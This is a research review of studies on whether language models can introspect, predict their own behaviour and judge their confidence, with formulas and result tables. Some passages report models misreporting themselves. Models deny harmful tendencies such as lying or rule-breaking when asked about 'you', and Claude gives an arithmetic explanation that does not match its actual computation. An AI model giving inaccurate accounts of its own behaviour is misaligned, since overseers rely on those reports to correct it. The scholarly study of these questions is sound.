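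Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on open models. They asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The answers fitted the training 100 per cent of the time for risky choices and 82 per cent for insecure code. In the third experiment, the model learned to get the other person in a conversation to say a secret word, without saying the word first or revealing what it was doing. Its answers to questions about the word fitted the training 72 per cent of the time when the word was "ring" and 68 per cent when it was "spring".

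Bozoukov and colleagues then found that very little has to change inside a model to produce these self-descriptions. A minimal adjustment to a single layer worked almost as well as fine-tuning every layer. Adding one fixed vector to the activations also worked almost as well, giving 100 per cent for risk and 87 per cent for insecure code. The vectors for the two behaviours had almost nothing in common, and the risk vector produced fitting answers about code only about a fifth of the time. This makes a general faculty of self-description unlikely. A constant push towards "risk" could make a model both choose the gamble and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers, without the answer depending on any record of its choices.

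Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made the task much harder to pass in this way. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Each character had five randomly assigned weights between −100 and +100, one for each attribute of the options, and always preferred the option with the higher score:

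$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the weight on attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is how much of that attribute option $o$ has, on a common scale. Suppose there are just two attributes, and Macbeth's weights are +40 for floor area and −80 for ceiling height. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 36 − 64 = −28, and one with values of 0.3 and 0.2 scores 12 − 16 = −4. Macbeth chooses the second condo because it scores higher, even though it is smaller and has a lower ceiling. Common sense about what people like in a home would not help anyone guess these weights.

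The models saw 50 choices by each character but never the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then used 5,000 new choices to work out what weights each model was using. These were close to the assigned weights. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The table shows the correlation between the reported weights and the weights in use, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

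| Reports by | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, which never saw the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The model fine-tuned on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model after practice in reporting weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the models practised on the correct weights of half the characters and were tested on the other half. Practice also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had trained into the models. For these, the models had to rely on their own assumptions about, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would like. The correlation for the new characters rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. People have reached about 0.80 at best in comparable studies.

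These reports are accurate and detailed, but they would not count as introspection under Binder and colleagues' definition, because a capable outsider could also estimate the weights from the training choices. Plunkett and colleagues did not train a second model to measure how well an outsider could do this. They acknowledge that they did not test whether the models were introspecting, and that learning to choose by certain weights may also have taught the models to state them.

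### Comparing a model with its near relatives

Even a second model trained on the same facts may not be a fair comparison. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that models predict each other better the more similar they are, and a model is most similar to itself. If Llama beats GPT-4o at predicting Llama's behaviour, the reason could simply be that GPT-4o is a very different model. The proper comparison would be with a model nearly identical to Llama.

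They therefore compared 21 open models from four families, including some that differed only in the random numbers that started their training. For each pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured a model's knowledge directly:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

where $P(S)$ is the probability that the model assigns to a sentence. They also asked the model in words which sentence was better, and measured how strongly it leaned towards one answer. If models have privileged access to their own knowledge, a model's spoken judgements should track its own probabilities more closely than they track a twin's.

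The models' judgements were mostly correct, but their correlation with the model's own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. Once Song and colleagues allowed for how similar two models were, they found that a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than another model's. Reporting the probability of a whole sentence may be too much to expect, since a model would have to add up a long series of next-word predictions. So they also tried a simpler task, asking which of two words better continued a text. They included nonsense texts and random strings of words so that models could not agree just by being right. Again, they found no advantage for a model's own probabilities.

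This is a serious objection to Binder and colleagues' interpretation of their main result, but it does not refute the result. Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning, and Binder's models could hardly predict their own behaviour without it either. Researchers could settle the matter by training a nearly identical model on a model's behaviour and testing whether the original still predicts itself more accurately.

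Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, came close to running that experiment. They trained several models to describe in words what makes particular patterns in Llama 3.1 8B's activations occur. On a scale of 0 to 100, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 when describing its own activations. Its close relatives did just as well, with the previous version scoring 77.0 and a version fine-tuned for chat scoring 77.1. An unrelated model of the same size, Qwen3-8B, scored 70.3, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored between 63.9 and 74.1 depending on how the researchers fed it the activations. Llama 3.1 8B's advantage over these two models may therefore not reflect privileged access to its own activations. The task is different from predicting behaviour, but the pattern is what Song and colleagues would expect.

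Lindsey accepts that a model can predict its own behaviour better than other models can predict it, and attributes this to the model's access to its own learned abstractions. This explanation doesn't require the model to monitor its own processing.

### Policy introspection

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested more recent models without any fine-tuning. The π in the title is the usual symbol for a policy, which for a language model is the probability it gives to each possible next word $a$ after the text so far, $s$. A model has policy introspection with respect to some property $f$ if it can directly and accurately compute

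$$f(\pi(a \mid s),\, s)$$

For instance, if $f$ is "the second word of the output", the model has to name that word without first writing the output. This definition is easier to satisfy than Binder's because it requires accuracy but not privileged access, so a model could meet it by being very predictable.

Naphade and colleagues' benchmark has four tasks. In the first, a model predicts one of the first ten words of its answer. In the second, it predicts which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning at length. In the third, it sees one of its own answers and picks which of five similarly worded questions produced it. In the fourth, it writes clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of itself to guess. Scores on the first task ranged from 38 to 60 per cent. Every model scored above 90 per cent on the clue game, so it was too easy to reveal much. Overall, models predicted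 themselves better than other models predicted them, and a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty (*p* = 0.021). This suggests that newer models may have some of the advantage without special training. But the study did not control for similarity between models, so the objection about near-twins applies here too.

The most striking result came from the dilemmas, where GPT-5.2's prediction of what it would decide after reasoning was closer to its eventual decisions than its immediate answer was. The researchers conclude that the model has access to its long-term policy. However, their examination of the internals of another model, Qwen3-32B, suggests a simpler explanation. When asked for a prediction, that model spread its attention more widely over the text of the dilemma, which they think leads to a more careful analysis. The request may therefore have improved GPT-5.2's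 answer without giving it any view of its future reasoning.

### Later replications

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) repeated Binder's comparison on questions about causes. They collected odd model behaviours from ordinary conversations and tested which changes to the prompt would stop them. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed the output of a small function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of such edits, each on its own behaviour and on the other's. Both improved, but the model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the one trained on its own.

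*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the opposite for explanations. A model's explanation of its answer helped predict its behaviour on related questions more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer. This held for every model family tested, including one that produces no written reasoning to consult. But the other model always came from a different family, so similarity is again a possible cause.

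Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, provide the best support for Binder's experiment on changed behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were missing. The target replies were based on the model's behaviour before this training, and a penalty discouraged that behaviour from drifting. It drifted somewhat anyway. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's replies matched the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time on exam questions with hints, 82 per cent on moral judgements and 63 per cent on whether to refuse a request, even though it had been trained to describe the old behaviour. Without the penalty, the replies matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

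They also copied activations from one run of the model into another. Changes that altered the model's answer tended to alter its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This result is expected if the model predicts an answer by partly computing it, as the self-simulation account proposes. The account also helps explain why results differ so much between tasks. A model can work out in a single step how it would answer an exam question without the hint, but it has no similar shortcut for working out how often an edit would change a long reply.

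In *Strangers to Themselves*, the broadest test so far, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often models did such things as give in to pressure, lie or break rules across many situations, and asked the models to predict these rates. They tested six smaller models and three leading ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the models were given a description of each situation, their predictions about themselves had a correlation of just 0.04 with their behaviour. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking them instead about "capable AI agents in general" gave predictions that had a correlation of 0.28 with their own behaviour.

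Other models' predictions about *themselves* matched a given model's behaviour even better, at 0.35. That figure is slightly too high for a fair comparison, because it averages several models' answers and so cancels some of their errors. A fairer measure is how much better each model's predictions fitted its own behaviour than they fitted any other model's, and the difference was only 0.02. On some of the tests, most of the reliable variation in behaviour was specific to the model, so there was plenty for a model to know about itself. The leading models were no better than the smaller ones at predicting themselves, although the margin of error doesn't rule out a modest improvement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews a similar result for sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. Models estimated their own temperature no better than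 they estimated other models'.

Blandfort and Pawar found that asking models about "you" rather than about AI agents in general mainly lowered their estimates of how often harmful behaviour occurs, by about 15 percentage points. On PropensityBench, a benchmark of harmful behaviour, models denied almost everything when asked about themselves but gave more varied answers about agents in general.

Fine-tuning four of the models on records of their own behaviour, as Binder had done, improved their predictions only for the kind of question they were trained on. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the answer to a single prompt is present in the model's activations just before it responds, so training can connect a report to that answer. A rate across hundreds of situations is not present at any one moment, so training can only teach the model the figure. The fine-tuning also changed the models' behaviour,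 so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. Guo and colleagues' penalty might reduce this problem, but they tested it on single prompts, not rates.

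## Whether self-prediction is metacognition, and how it differs from access to internal states

A model that predicts its own answer correctly may still be wrong about how it gets there. Researchers at Anthropic reported a clear example in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online series on the inner workings of models. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. They identified features, which are patterns in the activations that match recognisable concepts, and worked out which of them led to the answer.

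Claude works on the sum along two paths at once. One path is approximate and combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". The other works out only the last digit, which is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together, the paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked Claude how it got this answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They found the same features behind the answer in this conversation as before, so Claude had not switched to the method it described.

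Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests that Claude's explanation of a sum may differ from its computation because it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do them without such guidance. The tracing method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so it can't rule out some carrying elsewhere. Still, almost anyone would explain a sum the way Claude did, so the explanation is poor evidence about Claude. If the researchers had asked whether the answer would be odd, the path that computes the last digit could have supplied the right reply. Describing a computation requires information about how it ran, but self-prediction requires only the result.

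### Four routes to a correct self-prediction

Suppose someone asks a model whether it would change its answer to a history question if a user objected. The model predicts that it would, and a test confirms this. The model could have reached this prediction in at least four ways.

The model might simulate the exchange in its activations and use the result as its prediction. It might recall a self-description learned in training, such as "I tend to give way when users object". It might infer the answer from the prompt and its general knowledge of AI, since the question is obscure and chatbots often give way on obscure questions. Or it might monitor a current state, detecting that its answer has little support and predicting from this that it would give way.

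One correct prediction isn't enough to tell these routes apart, but researchers can try three kinds of test. They can compare the model's predictions with those of an outsider that has learned the same facts about it, alter the model's behaviour, or change an internal state while keeping the input the same.

| Route | An equally informed outsider competes | Researchers alter the behaviour | The internal state changes but the input does not |
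|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The model wins, unless the outsider computes in nearly the same way | Predictions follow the new behaviour | The prediction changes only if the simulated result does |
| Recall | The outsider does as well | Predictions stick to the old behaviour, unless the same training also changed the stored description | No change |
| Inference | The outsider does as well, or better if it is more capable | Predictions stay the same, unless the prompt gives the change away | No change |
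| Monitoring | The model wins | Predictions follow if the alteration affects the monitored state | The report changes, even if the answer would not |

Simulation and monitoring would usually both pass the first two tests, so researchers need to change the model's internal state to tell them apart. Suppose they weaken the support for the model's answer, but not enough to stop the model from giving and defending it. Simulation would lead to the same prediction as before, because the model would still respond the same way. But a model that monitored the support could report that the answer had become less secure.

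Binder and colleagues' results fit simulation best. Blandfort and Pawar's results seem to fit inference better, because models' predictions about themselves were no more accurate than their predictions about AI agents in general. A model may also combine them, for example by simulating its first answer and inferring what would happen next.

*Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes a problem that makes altering behaviour a less decisive test than it seems. Researchers usually alter behaviour by fine-tuning, which can also change a model's self-description. As with the models trained on risky choices, the description may then be true without depending on the tendency it describes. Binder and colleagues' experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because the fine-tuning that changed GPT-4o's behaviour contained only ordinary answers.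 It is hard to see how those could have taught the model a matching description of, for example, the second character of each new answer.

### Why self-prediction might count as early metacognition

If a model predicts its own behaviour better than a well-informed outsider can, and its predictions change when its behaviour does, it has up-to-date information about itself. Naphade and colleagues call this introspection. They compare its appearance in models without special training to theories that human metacognition also develops without explicit teaching.

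The student preparing for her exam uses simulation too. When she shuts the book and tries to list the five causes of the war, she runs the process that the exam will test and looks at the result. Nelson and Narens count this as monitoring, so a self-prediction can repeat the object-level work and still count as metacognition.

Human self-knowledge is also less direct than it feels. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their responses. In their best-known study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their responses by judging what would plausibly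 have caused them. In several of their studies, observers who had only heard about the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants.

Language models make a similar mistake. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which the correct option came first in every example the models saw. The models learned to choose the first option, but their explanations generally gave other reasons and did not mention the option's position.

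*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptical readings of the stocking study are wrong about what introspection should reveal. Knowing which pair you prefer is different from knowing what caused the preference, and the shoppers were wrong only about the cause. Claude's account of how it added numbers was also wrong about a process, so it doesn't show that a model would be equally wrong about a current state, such as which answer it is leaning towards.

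In *The Opacity of Mind*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers (2011) argues that people's access even to their current thoughts is always interpretive rather than direct. On this theory, people work out what they think by applying the same faculty they use to understand others to what they can perceive of themselves, including their inner speech and mental images. They may still know more about themselves than anyone else does, because nobody else hears their inner speech. If Carruthers is right, a model that rereads its own reasoning and interprets it as it would another model's does something quite like what people do.

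A person can draw a correct conclusion about herself without monitoring her own thinking. In an example from Morris and Plunkett, a person who has read that people judge how likely things are by how easily examples come to mind correctly guesses that she is doing so. To introspect, she would have to notice it happening.

### What self-prediction leaves out

Singh and colleagues object to reading self-prediction as introspection in a strong sense. A model asked for the last digit of the answer it would give to 36 + 59 can do the sum and report the 5. It could respond in exactly the same way to "What is the last digit of 36 + 59?", which isn't a question about the model. An outsider can't get the simulated answer from the prompt alone, but the model gets what it needs from first-order processing and doesn't need to represent that processing.

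Self-prediction also doesn't require the model to monitor its current states, since the question is about a prompt the model is not answering. The philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish define introspection as representing one's own current mental states in a way that lets one use the information to control behaviour. Recalling that one tends to take risks would not meet this definition, even if the memory were accurate. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, adopt a similar framework, though they prefer the term "internal states".

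A self-prediction also doesn't have to regulate anything. In the standard experiment, the model gives its prediction to the researchers, then answers the original question in a fresh conversation that doesn't contain the prediction, so it can't use it. The student, by contrast, treats the two causes she could list as a fact about her memory, compares it with her standard and rereads the chapter. A self-prediction could play the same role if a model used it to decide, for instance, to look something up before answering. On its own, it is only a possible input to the metacognitive loop.

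### Comșa and Shanahan's lightweight definition

Comșa and Shanahan propose a definition of introspection that is easier to meet. They count a model's self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism, and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They illustrate the definition with two conversations with Google's Gemini models.

In one example, Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process as brainstorming, choosing images and revising. It also said it had "read the poem aloud several times", which it could not have done. Comșa and Shanahan allow that parts of the account might loosely match something in the model. For example, "Thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" might correspond to features for elephants activating. But they consider it far more likely that Gemini was imitating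 how people describe writing poems, so they don't count the report as introspection.

The other conversation was about sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness. A model can't look up this setting, and it can't have learned the current value in training because the user can change it in each conversation. When asked directly, Gemini usually answered that it had no temperature. Comșa and Shanahan then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and estimate the temperature from that sentence. At a low setting, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and estimated that the temperature was low. At a high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and estimated that the temperature was high.

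Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the style of the sentence, the model reasoned about the style, and the reasoning produced the report. They add that a model could do the same reasoning in a hidden inner monologue. Even then, the report would not meet Lindsey's requirement that the state influence it internally, without passing through words the model has already produced. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* suggests that a definition like this is plausible only if it specifies the kind of causal link required.

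Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, use an analogy to show that a correct self-report can be caused by the state it describes without being introspective. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person correctly reports a fever, and the fever caused the report, but they learned of it by reading a thermometer rather than by introspection.

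Song and colleagues, who include the three researchers behind the grammar experiments, also tested the temperature example on four GPT and Gemini models. They asked the models for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures), at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. In a second experiment, models did no better than chance at judging the temperature used to generate either their own sentences or other models' sentences. These results suggest that such reports often fail to be accurate, which even the lightweight definition requires, though Comșa and Shanahan had not claimed that the reports were reliable.

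### Privileged access at equal cost

A person can tell that she is hungry without watching her own behaviour, while other people have to watch it or ask her. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain privileged access. Song and colleagues turn the idea into a test. On their definition, a system introspects when it learns about its internal states in a way that an outsider with no inside knowledge could not match in reliability without doing more computation. If $R$ is a process's reliability and $C$ its cost, an introspective process $P$ must satisfy

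$$R(P) > R(Q) \quad \text{for every outside process } Q \text{ with } C(Q) \le C(P)$$

Cost here means the amount of computation, so running the same process on less efficient hardware makes no difference. The process doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. If a model could read its temperature from its own internal configuration, and an outsider would need a probe that takes a lot of computation to do the same, the model would be introspecting.

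This is a much harder test than a comparison with a second model. Even after its training, GPT-4o mispredicted its own answers about half the time. With randomness turned off, an outsider could predict its answer with almost perfect accuracy by asking GPT-4o the original question, using about the same amount of computation. Taken literally, the criterion therefore excludes Binder and colleagues' result, although Song and colleagues cite that result as evidence of privileged access.

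Singh and colleagues point out a related ambiguity in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, in which models reported how much weight they gave different factors when making choices. The models had privileged access compared with an observer who saw a single conversation, but not compared with one who could collect many choices and calculate those weights from them. Any claim of privileged access therefore needs to specify what the observer can see and do.

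The criterion also makes introspection depend on the tools available to outsiders. If researchers invented a probe that could measure some internal state with little compute, a model that had been introspecting on that state would no longer count as doing so, even though nothing inside it had changed. That would be odd in a theory of how minds work, but it suits Song and colleagues, who want introspection to let people rely on a model's reports instead of an external evaluator.

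A model could use information about itself to change its plan even if someone else could have obtained that information just as easily, much as the person who reads the thermometer can still decide to stay in bed when others can read it too. For coordination, the information only has to reach the process that needs it in time to make a difference.

### Second-order computation

Singh and colleagues accept that introspection requires privileged access but argue that a report must also come from a second-order representation of the model's own processing. Their comparison with reflective programs illustrates this second requirement. Suppose a navigation program has stored 12 as the distance to a town. An ordinary program can add 12 to another distance. A reflective program could also look up which part of its code produced the 12, find that it came from an out-of-date map, and recalculate the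 distance before relying on it.

In self-simulation, the model may treat its simulated answer the way the ordinary program treats the 12, extracting the last digit without representing the answer as its own or recording how it arose. Singh and colleagues similarly doubt that models show introspection when they explain their own activations better than other models' activations. A model already processes activations in its own format, while another model has to learn to translate them, so this advantage doesn't require a separate ability to introspect.

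It is harder to say what would satisfy the condition, because philosophers disagree about what makes one state *about* another. Singh and colleagues use an example from the philosopher William Ramsey. A bimetallic strip bends as the temperature changes, but calling it a representation of temperature explains little unless some system uses it as a stand-in for temperature. Singh and colleagues acknowledge having no direct test for second-order computation, and suggest three kinds of evidence that would strengthen the case for it.

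If a feature represents "my answer is poorly supported", it should respond to different sorts of poor support, such as a faint memory or two conflicting ones. Other processes should use it as information about the model's own processing, for example to hedge an answer or check a fact. Researchers should also be able to separate it from whatever cue normally triggers it. If the feature became active whenever a question contained rare words, even when the model could answer easily, it would be detecting rare words rather than poor support. Because other processes must use the feature, evidence of control can also help show that a system is monitoring itself.

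### Theories of introspection behind the two conditions

The demand for second-order computation comes from one family of theories about human introspection. David Armstrong and William Lycan described an inner sense that scans a person's mental states. David Rosenthal argued that people have higher-order thoughts about those states, and Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed that people may have a dedicated mechanism for monitoring them. Singh and colleagues criticize the claim that language models have a special capacity of this sort. They accept that a model could more easily satisfy a theory like Carruthers's, in which self-knowledge comes from inference.

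On Alex Byrne's theory of transparency, someone who is asked whether she believes it will rain answers by thinking about the weather. Self-simulation looks much the same, because a model that is asked how it would answer a question about Kazakhstan considers Kazakhstan. If people often learn their own beliefs this way, it would be unfair to dismiss a model's self-prediction just because it starts from first-order processing. But the person ends up with a thought about herself, "I believe it will rain", and can then ask whether she has good grounds for that belief. The self-prediction experiments don't show that a model forms an equivalent thought about itself.

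Privileged access presupposes less about mechanism. Either an inner sense or Byrne's procedure could provide it, since no one else can discover what a person believes just by considering the weather. It is harder to reconcile with theories on which people mainly interpret themselves as they interpret others. Comșa and Shanahan base their definition on these theories, so they don't require privileged access. Someone who accepts their definition and someone who accepts Singh and colleagues' could agree about everything that happens inside a model and still disagree about whether it introspects.

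### What reliable access requires

For a system to act on its reports about itself, those reports need to be caused by the states they describe. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for this dependence by repeating the experiment with fictional characters and hidden preferences on open models. They trained Qwen3-32B only to make the characters' choices. Early in training, the model made good choices on a basis it could not describe, much as Claude did with addition. Its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only about 0.25 with the preferences its choices revealed. Later, these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

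Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of training one layer at a time to find out what had changed. In the version that reported accurately, the preferences depended on layers five or six places earlier in the network. A smaller model normally gave poor reports, but these became much better when they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers out of 40. They hypothesize that the parts of the model that put information into words can use it only if it is available early enough.

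They then trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on the choices of one character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported its preferences accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns of contributions were more alike in the accurate models, with an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical. They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the training's effect.

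This is good evidence that a model's reports and choices can have a common cause. It is weaker evidence about any particular model, because the two groups' scores overlapped. Some accurate models had low similarity, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these might be "correct confabulators", which produce true reports through an unrelated process. A common cause also doesn't establish second-order computation. A stored preference for quiet washing machines could affect both a choice and a reported number without the model representing that preference as its own.

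The connection between state and report also has to hold in new contexts. A stored self-description such as "I am risk-seeking" may be accurate for the situations covered in training but wrong elsewhere, and as Morris and Plunkett point out, training can't supply a description for every situation. A report that depends on the current state is more likely to stay accurate. So far, there is limited evidence that models can produce such reports across tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but neither universal nor reliable.

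Finally, the system must seldom report a state that is absent. Suppose that an internal fault occurs in 2 per cent of conversations, and that a model reports it in 80 per cent of the conversations where it occurs and 5 per cent of those where it doesn't. In 10,000 conversations, the model would correctly report 160 of the 200 faults and raise 490 false alarms. Only about a quarter of its reports would be true, so if it stopped to check after every report, most of the checks would find no fault. If the fault occurred in half of all conversations, 94 per cent of its reports would be true. An experiment that creates a state in half of its trials can therefore make a model's reports look far more trustworthy than they would be in ordinary use.

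## Judging whether one's own answer is right, and acting on the judgement

A model's rating of its own answer has the most obvious use of any report the model can make about itself. The model could use the rating to decide whether to give the answer, withhold it, look it up or delegate the question.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

Suppose again that a model has given "Nur-Sultan" as the capital of Kazakhstan. To estimate how confident the model was, a researcher can ask it, and may get the reply "95 per cent". The researcher can also look up the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, ask the question twenty times and count how often the same answer comes back, or train a probe to predict from the activations whether the answer is right.

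All of these methods have weaknesses. Stated numbers are coarse. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) cites a study in which more than 78 per cent of ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers. Token probabilities are finer but often too extreme, so researchers usually moderate them by dividing the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. A high probability may also mean only that the wording is common. Repeated sampling takes many runs, and twenty identical answers can all be wrong. A probe must be trained on questions with known answers and may fail on new kinds of question.

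Much of this work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which found that larger models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice and true/false questions when the questions were in the right format. For open questions, the researchers had the model propose an answer and then estimate P(True), the probability that the answer was true. They also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, without considering any particular answer. This ability partly carried over to new tasks, but the estimates were less well calibrated there.

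P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained a relevant source or a hint, so the estimate did not depend on the topic alone. But a model could have raised its estimate in response to the added text without using any information about its own state.

### Calibration and sensitivity

Calibration is how closely confidence matches the rate of being right. Sensitivity is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli illustrates the difference with two imaginary models. Model A gives 90 per cent confidence for every answer and is right 90 per cent of the time. Model B is right 80 per cent of the time, and gives 95 per cent confidence when it is right and 60 per cent when it is wrong.

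A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to check. Expected calibration error, a common measure of miscalibration, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

Model A's error is 0 and Model B's is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 16 points, because all the answers Model B rates at 95 per cent are right and all those it rates at 60 per cent are wrong. Model B is much worse by this measure, even though you could pick out every mistake from its confidence ratings.

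The usual measure of sensitivity is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

Model A scores 0.5, which is chance, and Model B scores 1. Suppose a third model rates three right answers at 95, 85 and 60 and two wrong answers at 70 and 50. Of the six pairs of a right and a wrong answer, only one is in the wrong order (60 against 70), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Taking 40 points off every rating would make the calibration much worse but leave the AUROC unchanged.

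### Allowing for the difficulty of the task

AUROC has a drawback: as *The future of metacognition research* explains, it also depends on how well someone does the task itself. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, shows why. Suppose a model has to decide whether reviews are positive or negative. Each review produces a noisy internal signal, and the model answers "positive" if the signal is above a cut-off. Its sensitivity on the task, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average signals for the two kinds of review, in standard deviations:

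$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of positive reviews that the model labels positive, $F$ is the share of negative reviews that it labels positive, and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. If $H$ is 84 per cent and $F$ is 16 per cent, d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2.

An ideal observer, whose confidence uses all the information in the signal, could report "sure" whenever the signal is more than one standard deviation from the cut-off.

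| | Harder task (d′ = 1) | Easier task (d′ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 69% | 84% |
| Right answers rated "sure" | 45% | 59% |
| Wrong answers rated "sure" | 22% | 14% |
| AUROC of the confidence | 0.61 | 0.73 |

The observer judges its own answers as well as it can in both columns, but its AUROC is lower on the harder task. To correct for task difficulty, psychologists calculate meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings, and divide it by the actual d′. This ratio is 1 in both columns. If someone doing the easier task gave "sure" ratings at the rates in the harder column, their meta-d′ would be 1 and their d′ would still be 2, so the ratio would be 0.5.

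Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, calculated this ratio for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the". The ratios ran from about 0.65 to about 0.90, so the models' confidence reflected much of the available information, but not all. The ratio and AUROC sometimes ranked results differently. For example, Mistral had a higher ratio on the speech-or-writing task than DeepSeek had on the positive-or-negative task, but a lower AUROC.

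The ratio can only be calculated for choices between two alternatives, and most questions people ask a chatbot don't offer one. Cacioli applied it to open-ended questions in an earlier version of the same paper, but later withdrew those results. Without such a choice, d′ and meta-d′ were both calculated from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio was bound to be close to 1 whatever the model's ability.

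Even on suitable tasks, the ratio still depends somewhat on task performance and, according to *Measuring metacognitive performance*, can vary a good deal when the same people take a test twice. But Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, found no alternative that was clearly better.

For open-ended questions, Cacioli instead used a measure from information theory, which gives the share of uncertainty about whether an answer is right that knowing the model's confidence removes. Among four small models, this share ranged from 0.15 for Gemma-2 to 0.30 for the base version of Llama 3. When Cacioli kept only the more confident half of the answers, accuracy rose more for Llama, from 47.8 to 74.0 per cent, than for Gemma, from 62.7 to 80.1 per cent. An outside program selected the answers, so the gains indicate how much a system could improve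 by using confidence, not that the models used it themselves.

Cacioli's paper also shows how much these measures depend on how answers are marked. The original scoring program had marked 53 per cent of one model's correct answers as wrong, and 26 per cent of another's, mainly because it failed to recognise a correct name inside a longer sentence. After Cacioli corrected the program, the earlier finding that less accurate models had more informative confidence disappeared on one of the two question sets and weakened on the other.

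### What models learn when trained to judge themselves

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, asked what a model learns when researchers train it to predict whether it will be right. They used ten open-weight models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, which the models answered without writing out any reasoning. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the correct option. They also measured its output consistency, which is how far its probabilities concentrate on one option, right or wrong:

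$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

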